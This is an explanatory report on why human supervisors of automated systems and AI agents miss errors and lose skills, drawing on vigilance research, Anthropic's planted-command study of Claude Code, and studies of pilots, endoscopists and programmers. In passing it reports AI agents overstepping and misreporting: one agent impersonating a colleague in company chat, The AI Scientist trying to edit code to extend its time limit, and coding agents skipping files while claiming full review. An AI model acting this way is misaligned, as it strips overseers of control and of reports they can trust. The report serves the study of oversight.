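Extra time does not reliably solve the problem. Becker and colleagues report that the effect persisted when people were forced to wait before answering, and when live feedback showed them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. The effect disappeared when people were asked which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, but it returned when a second question asked whether the chosen item really was a target. A reviewer who must approve or reject a command faces the same kind of yes-or-no question.

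Some of the effect may be a reasonable response to the odds. Let p be the proportion of cases that contain a target. An observer who wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible should report a target only if the evidence is at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

times as likely with a target as without one. If both errors cost the same, this threshold is 1 when half the cases contain a target and 99 when 1% do. A student who loses nothing by missing a letter may be right to want stronger evidence when letters are rare. The same caution would be a mistake at an airport, because missing a bomb is far more than 99 times as bad as searching a harmless bag.

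The vigilance decrement grows with time on watch, but the low-prevalence effect depends on how common targets are, so it can affect even a rested reviewer early in a shift. The two effects can be hard to separate. Mackworth's observers may have become more cautious partly because they learned during the watch how rare the double jumps were. In other vigilance experiments, people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more of them, even after the signals became rare.

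### Seeing the same prompt again

People habituate to a particular stimulus. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software shows the same drug interaction warning every time a doctor renews a patient's prescription. By the twentieth renewal, the doctor recognises the box by its shape and closes it without reading it. If the doctor would still read a warning that looked different, habituation is the likely cause. If they would overlook that one too, their attention has probably declined more generally.

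Counting closed warnings is not enough to show habituation, because the doctor may have considered the interaction the first time and decided that the drug was worth the risk. Closing the later warnings quickly would then be reasonable. A better test is to show the doctor a warning that looks the same but contains new information.

Early vigilance researchers borrowed habituation from the study of animal learning to explain the vigilance decrement, which may be one reason people still confuse the two. But habituation should depend mainly on how often prompts appear and how similar they look, whether they come in one short, busy session or over a whole week.

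Users of AI agents often face repeated requests for permission. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Habituation could cause this, but so could the rarity of dangerous requests or growing trust in the agent.

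### Trusting the system

Complacency and automation bias both involve trusting a system, but they differ in what the person does with the evidence. Suppose AI software reports that an X-ray shows no fracture. A complacent radiologist barely looks at the image before signing the report. A radiologist with automation bias examines the image, notices a faint line that could be a fracture, and still accepts the software's answer.

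Hallsworth writes in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that "reliability breeds trust, which breeds complacency." In a 1996 experiment described in an unsigned online summary, *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, Molloy and Parasuraman tested how well people notice a single automation failure. In a simplified flight simulation, some participants monitored an automated engine display while also doing a tracking task and managing fuel, and others only monitored the display.

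Participants with all three tasks were worse at detecting the automation failure than people were at detecting the same malfunctions under manual control, which makes it less likely that the malfunction was simply hard to see. More of these participants noticed the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who monitored only the engine display did equally well in both periods. This suggests that complacency depends partly on competing work, since someone who trusts the automation can spend their attention elsewhere.

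Checking a reliable system less can be sensible, just as Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer can sensibly pass low-risk drafts unread. If a system makes one error in 10,000 cases, a check takes a minute and an error takes an hour to repair, then reviewers who check every case spend about 167 hours to save one hour of repair. Checking less becomes a problem when the reviewer overestimates the system's reliability.

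A researcher can test for automation bias by giving people the same cases with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. If they do worse with wrong advice than with none, the advice has misled them. The researcher also has to record whether people looked at the contrary evidence, for example by tracking their eyes, because people who never looked would make the same errors through complacency.

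Language models may strengthen automation bias because they can explain and defend their output. Hallsworth argues that fluent explanations with sensible caveats give the impression that the system is checking itself, which encourages the reviewer to relax. This is commentary, and he cites no experiment that tests it. Anthropic's engineers had a similar concern about the classifier that approves or blocks their AI agent's actions in place of the user. They withhold the agent's explanations from the classifier so that a persuasive one cannot lead it to approve a dangerous action. Human users who read the explanation before deciding don't have this protection.

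### What a high approval rate can show

People often take a high approval rate as evidence that reviewers are not paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; an earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that such a high rate suggests many users are approving by reflex.

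The approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers miss errors. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, a reviewer who refuses only that command approves 99.9%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 prompts in every 1,000, so most of their refusals are of harmless commands. They may refuse these because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind. Two users could therefore have the same 97% approval rate even if only one of them refused the dangerous command.

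Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. But turning off prompts is a deliberate choice, and we can infer little from it about how carefully other people read the prompts they still get.

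Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users are evidently willing to say no to the agent. The difference is also what we would expect if people habituate to frequent, similar prompts but pay attention to an occasional plan.

However, a plan gives the user more to disagree with. A safe plan may still solve the wrong problem, and rejecting it before the work starts is an easy way to change direction. If 39% of plans need changes and 3% of commands should not run, perfectly attentive users would produce exactly these figures. A fair comparison would use plans and commands with known faults and measure what share of the faults users catch in each.

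### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its classifier on the same commands.

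The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. In 800 cases only the classifier blocked the command, and in 6 cases only the tester did. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of the ones it missed. If their successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6.

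The study has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode, which uses the classifier, would become the default on several plans. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't distinguish a consistently careless reviewer from a careful one who slipped once. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about protection against malicious instructions.

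The classifier's score also depends on which actions it is tested on. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. These actions were probably harder to judge than the planted commands, because whether they were dangerous often depended on what the user had agreed to.

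Evidence from real use also favours the classifier. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because a model graded the sessions and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

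Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. If it did not, the later group may have included more people who click through prompts quickly.

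Even if the sessions themselves caused the decline, the study cannot tell us which effect was responsible. Changes to the experiment could help to separate them:

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Give testers a half-hour break | They catch more commands after the break |
| Habituation | Change the appearance of the prompt | They catch more commands in the new format |
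| Low-prevalence effect | Plant similar dangerous commands throughout | They catch a larger share of them |
| Complacency | Let testers see the agent make ordinary mistakes | They read later commands more carefully |
| Automation bias | Remove the agent's explanations | Testers who read the command reject it more often |

None of these tests would fully isolate one cause. A break could also reduce habituation, and planting more dangerous commands could make testers trust the agent less.

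It would also help to know how often the testers refused harmless commands, which Anthropic does not report. If they refused 3% of harmless commands early in the session and 0.5% later, d′ would be 0.93 both times, and the testers would only have become more reluctant to refuse. If they refused 3% throughout, d′ would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.24, and they would later have barely been able to tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

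Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with the study if they do so under better conditions than the testers had. A developer who approves one important change a day to their own system has fewer prompts to get used to and more to lose than the testers did. But if the same change is the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, the developer may be little more likely than the testers to stop it.

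## How supervisors lose track of what the system is doing

A reviewer can read a request carefully and still be unable to judge it. When a coding agent asks for permission to delete a folder, the command is clear, but whether it is safe depends on what the agent put in the folder twenty steps earlier and what it will do next. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so its testers could have stopped them without following the rest of the session. Other errors are harder to see because each step looks reasonable on its own.

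### Three levels of situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels, which are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A person can have the first without the other two. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. According to slides from Endsley's company, SA Technologies, the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed, a plane descending at that angle loses only about 800 feet per minute.

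If that is what happened, the crew could see the number they had entered but misunderstood what it meant. They would have expected a gentle descent to the runway while the aircraft was descending about four times as fast. To catch the mistake, they needed to compare the number with something else, such as how quickly they were losing height, rather than just reread it.

An agent's log can mislead its reader in the same way. A user may have a record of every page the agent opened and every command it ran, yet not know whether the task is on course or what the agent will do next.

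### Doing the work and watching it

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how automation affects people's awareness of what a system is doing. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform worse after a period in which automation did the work. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and looked at how much control people kept. In route planning, for example, a system with a low level of automation might suggest routes for a person to choose from, while a highly automated one might choose the route itself and leave the person to watch.

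The expert system then failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had. Poor vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback could all have contributed to this loss, but Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information.

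Someone who was driven to a place may not be able to find the way back. A driver looking for a new office has to decide which landmarks matter, predict where each turn leads and correct mistakes, while a passenger sees the same streets without doing any of this. Similarly, a programmer who writes a billing function has to decide what should happen when a customer gets a refund, but someone who reads the finished function may never think of the question.

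In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber explored intermediate levels of automation, at which people and computers share a task, as a way to keep operators involved. Having operators do everything by hand would keep them involved, but it would remove most of the benefit of automation.

### From the goal to the result

Mitchell and colleagues point out that a person overseeing an AI agent has to remember its goal, earlier actions and plan while new information keeps appearing in different places. They cite research in which experienced developers coped by treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. This saves time, but the user will miss any error that arises after the plan is made.

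*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". A task in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reviewer can lose track of what the agent is doing. Twelve employees of a large technology company asked Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits a year.

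The goal leaves out where the family lives and which days they would visit, which both affect the price, but it still sounds complete. The natural plan is to look up the pass and ticket prices, multiply the ticket prices by four and subtract, and a reviewer would have no reason to object to it.

The agent made the errors during its tool calls, the individual actions it uses to open pages, click and read. Most often, it could not find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. It also left the website's box for claiming residents' prices unticked. The result was a single sum that showed neither the estimate nor the assumption about residency.

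Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent estimated the child's price in six of them. Three participants noticed this, but none arrived at the correct figure. Only two participants noticed the assumption about residency, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

If the estimated ticket price is $10 too low, the saving over four visits comes out $40 too low even though every calculation is correct, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error. To find it, a reviewer has to ask where each number came from.

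The step that explains a problem can also be far back in the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 of its 98 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who opened the log halfway through would have seen only an agent waiting for a colleague, and would have had to read back more than thirty turns to find the explanation.

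Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the error typically occurred about 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of all the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven runs.

An AI model annotated these runs, and no one has yet checked how often human annotators would agree with it. In the runs that had an earlier human label for where the error began, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time. The runs show that a log often contains the evidence needed to catch an error, but because they had no human supervisors, they don't show how often a person would find it.

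### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Passi and Singh studied supervision in a computational biology laboratory whose researchers test how well agents do ordinary scientific work. One task used videos of fruit flies moving while a small light went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group.

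The agent's final numbers were within the permitted margin, so the researchers at first thought it had succeeded. When they went back over what the agent had done, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

Suppose four flies speed up by 2, 4, 6 and 12 millimetres per second when a light comes on. The average increase is 6, so an agent that looks only at the third fly gets the right answer. If it looks only at the fourth, its answer is twice the average. A supervisor who checks only the result would approve the first run without learning that the same method can give a wrong answer.

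For another task, the lead researcher used a graph to check whether an analysis was still on course. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. A walking fly moves its left and right front legs alternately, so the two lines on the graph should rise and fall in turn. If they do not, something has already gone wrong. The researcher can see this in seconds without reading the agent's log, but only because he knows how flies walk.

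Some errors don't show in the graph. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the program runs without an error message, but the labels no longer match the fly's movements. If each swing lasts ten frames, the agent mislabels the first or last frame of every swing, along with one frame just outside it.

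People can also steer an agent before it starts, by limiting what it can access or telling it how to do the work. The researchers could have told the agent to use every fly, for instance, but only if they had foreseen that it might leave some out. A limit also works only if the agent cannot remove it. Passi and Singh note that The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI, tried to change its code to extend a time limit when its experiments ran too long.

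This fieldwork shows how such failures happen but doesn't measure how common they are. Unlike most supervisors, the researchers knew the correct method, had time to investigate and were looking for failures. Even so, they initially accepted the result based on one fly.

### Checks that could not reveal the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how far people get when checking an agent's work. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic tests in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a silent defect, such as breaking one of the task's less obvious requirements. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

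In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but it silently ignored refunds. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would reveal this defect, because the code would return $50 instead of zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not.

Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects:

| What the participant did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
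| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28 out of 71, or 39%. When they failed to fix a defect, they had usually done some checking. In 23 tasks they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant, so in Endsley's terms they perceived the evidence without understanding it.

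Participants rarely knew when they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Experienced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing the code may explain part of the difference. But they also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, perhaps because they stopped to read and think.

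After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks were specific to the task, and they were better at recognising what the results meant, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of this improvement. The rates also depend on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and only 8% in the hardest.

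A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after code that had failed the tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success makes people less careful again.

### Whether fuller logs or summaries help

The simplest remedy would be to show reviewers everything the agent did, but that can be a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of U.S. presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words per minute would take half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer. Developers seldom review this much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews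 in which 17 developers described overseeing agents through spot checks and rules of thumb.

A shorter account takes less time to read but may omit something the supervisor needs. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 participants answers from Magentic-UI along with one of three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to the evidence, or a checklist of what a correct answer required, together with the agent's assumptions. The full log was always available.

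| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one properly. The checklist directs attention to what the answer depends on, such as an estimated ticket price. However, each kind of summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Some participants also found the checklist confusing because it separated the answer from the process that led to it.

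For a third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this interface and others with one based on the original. They made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface and 35 with the other. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the other.

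The new interface made people faster and more confident, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two additional correct judgements with the new interface came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the old one. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

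A study this small could easily miss a moderate improvement. Participants could also use the web to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. On the other hand, the researchers wrote the checklists by hand, and software might produce worse ones. The checklists were based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, that requirement got a green tick.

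*AgentGUI* (2026) tested another interface for following an agent's work, with better results. Eight people answered questions about what agents had done in two research tasks. They got 93% right with the new interface and 80% with an existing dashboard that contained the same kinds of information, so a better layout can help people understand a log. But the researchers supplied the questions, which supervisors would have to think of themselves. Someone who can find a ticket price in seconds when asked may never think to check whether the agent estimated it.

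Better presentation also cannot correct a false record. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Wang and colleagues cite research by Smyth and colleagues in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, the agents claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the gap. To discover that anything was missing, a reviewer would have had to compare the agent's report with a separate record of which files it had opened.

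## How supervisors lose the skill to take over

A person can take over from a system only if they know how to do the work, even if they have a complete and accurate record of what the system has done. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through disuse. Failure to learn affects newcomers who have only ever supervised the system and so never acquired the ability. Organisational loss occurs when a company or public body no longer has the experienced staff, training and procedures to do the work without the system.

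All three differ from a lapse of attention, which an alarm can correct. A pilot who has forgotten how to navigate without a computer will struggle even when fully alert. To tell lost skill from inattention, a researcher can warn people that they are about to take over, give them time to understand the situation, and see whether they still do worse than people who do the job every day.

### One takeover a year

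Suppose an automated system needs a person to take over once every 2,000 hours of operation. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so someone who supervises one such system gets about one takeover a year. If takeovers come at random, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−1), or 37%. If there are ten equally common kinds of fault, the supervisor meets each kind about once a decade. Someone who does the same job by hand and makes a decision every ten minutes gets to practice on 12,000 decisions a year.

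A more reliable system gives its supervisor even less practice. If a system needs a takeover once every 20,000 hours, its supervisor can expect four in a forty-year career. Watching ten such systems at once would mean ten times as many takeovers, but would leave less time to follow what each system is doing.

How much a person forgets with so little practice depends on the kind of skill.

### What airline pilots forget

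*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong. Aviation rules reflect a similar difference. A pilot may fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but may not fly by instruments after more than six months without flying.

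Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work while they watch. Casner and colleagues tested how this affects pilots' skills by putting 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 hours' experience, including 623 in the past year. If they had to take over once every 2,000 hours, each would do so about once every three years.

The pilots' handling skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. When the pilots flew with both off while approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude 5 times in 48, compared with 1 in 48 on autopilot. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

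The pilots found navigation harder. Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer and had them navigate by radio beacon, a method they had all learned but none had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly. But seven misjudged the point where a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

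The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned of them:

| Fault | Pilots who noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Wrong heading display | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
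| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but they often did not identify the problem in time to avoid the consequences. If they suddenly had to take over from the automation, pilots like these could probably keep the aircraft steady but might struggle to diagnose what had gone wrong.

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so their results do not prove that automation eroded the pilots' skills. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults. Those who said they sometimes practised such faults in training did no better than the rest. The evidence that skills decayed is stronger for navigation, because all 16 pilots reported considerable training in using the beacons.

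Inattention could also explain some of the errors. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight closely in their everyday work and lost the skill as a result. But they recorded the thoughts during the same simulator sessions, so mind-wandering may have caused the errors directly. The evidence against a direct effect is that the pilots' minds wandered only 5% of the time when they navigated without the flight computer, compared with 20% when they had it.

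### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Hospitals record how well doctors perform before and after adopting a tool, which allows a comparison that the pilot study lacks. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

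In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. The clinics used the software on some days and not others, so the same 19 doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations, or 22.4%. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means that they found adenomas in roughly one fewer patient for every 17 examined without AI.

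Patients in the later period were slightly younger than those in the earlier one, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that other differences between the patients probably remain. She also points out that the study does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they were busier in the later period and hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. The study by Budzyń and colleagues also lacked a useful comparison group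 of clinics that never introduced AI.

Even if AI did cause the fall, forgetting seems an unlikely explanation. These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and 47% of the examinations analysed from the second period were still unassisted. Their practice without AI had roughly halved over three months, a much smaller change than four months without flying. A change of habit is more plausible. Zhou mentions research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to mark a growth may search less actively when it is off.

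It is also unclear how much the change mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination to 0.063. But these are so uncommon that the data are compatible with a rise or fall of almost half.

A later Norwegian trial did not find deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

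| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. Six of the 13 doctors had a lower detection rate at the end, five had a higher one, and the researchers counted two as unchanged.

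For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a decline to about 23% or an increase to about 31%. It excludes a drop in the odds as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline limited to the smallest growths. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling, because their first and last periods were on average about 17 months apart.

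Both studies could be right, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, which would fit a habit that fades once the software is gone. That would be reassuring for a clinic that gives up AI permanently, but less so for one whose system fails for an afternoon, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Long studies like this have the same difficulty separating the effect of AI from the experience doctors gain in the meantime.

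### Programmers who never learn the skill

The pilots and most of the doctors learned their work before they had much automation, but a new programmer may have an AI assistant from the first day. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

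The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was in debugging (finding and explaining faults), which supervisors of AI-written code particularly need to be able to do. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which probably taught them how to debug.

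How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. The four who just had it write the code finished fastest and averaged 39%. The four who repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have been the most likely to ask about concepts.

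A quiz taken straight after one short session measures what people learned that day. It can't show that anyone lost a skill, since nobody had used the library before, or that the AI group would still be behind after a month of using the library at work. Shen and Tamkin do show that completing a task with AI is a poor substitute for learning to do it, at least at first.

Supervisors who take over from a coding agent also have to continue its work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can do this. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code and added new features without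 the agent.

Students with the agent produced better first versions but understood them much less well. They did slightly better at adding the new features, apparently because they started with code that worked. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the chatbot did better. That comparison may favour the chatbot group, because it takes a stronger programmer to write an equally good first version without an agent, and a 12-question test of prior knowledge may not fully correct for this. When someone takes over, good work can partly make up for their not understanding it, but less so if they are taking over because the work has gone wrong.

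With the agent, weaker students submitted first versions as accurate as those of stronger students but understood their code less well. An employer who looks only at finished work could therefore easily choose the wrong person to take over.

AI help does not always prevent people from learning. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who trained with a code generator later did about as well without it as those who had trained unaided. A week later they were slightly ahead, though this could have been chance. They had also practised changing code by hand during training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI detection performed better in their later colonoscopies. The study used existing records and compared only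 six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Still, software that points out a growth leaves the trainee to examine and remove it, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole task.

Working programmers who use AI may also do less of the work that maintains their skill. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said they found and fixed bugs about as often with AI as without it. But they said that with AI they spent less time reading documentation and stepping through code line by line with a debugger, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They may be learning less from each bug they fix, although the survey recorded their impressions and did not test their skills.

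A sudden loss of AI does not necessarily make people less productive. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT, based on data from 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, so hardly anyone had relied on it long enough to forget much.

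### When nobody is left who can do the work

An organisation can lose the ability to take over from an automated system even if its employees keep their skills. Suppose an insurer has 100 people who assess claims by hand. It buys software that handles 90% of the claims and keeps ten assessors for the rest. If the software fails, those ten can process only a tenth of the claims.

Staff turnover then reduces the remaining skill. If 10% of the assessors leave each year and the insurer trains their replacements only to supervise the software, then after ten years about 35% of the team will have done the job by hand. The insurer may not notice, because day-to-day work no longer requires the skill. Turnover also removes the experienced assessors who would naturally have trained newcomers. Written procedures can become useless too, if they refer to forms, databases or departments that no longer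 exist.

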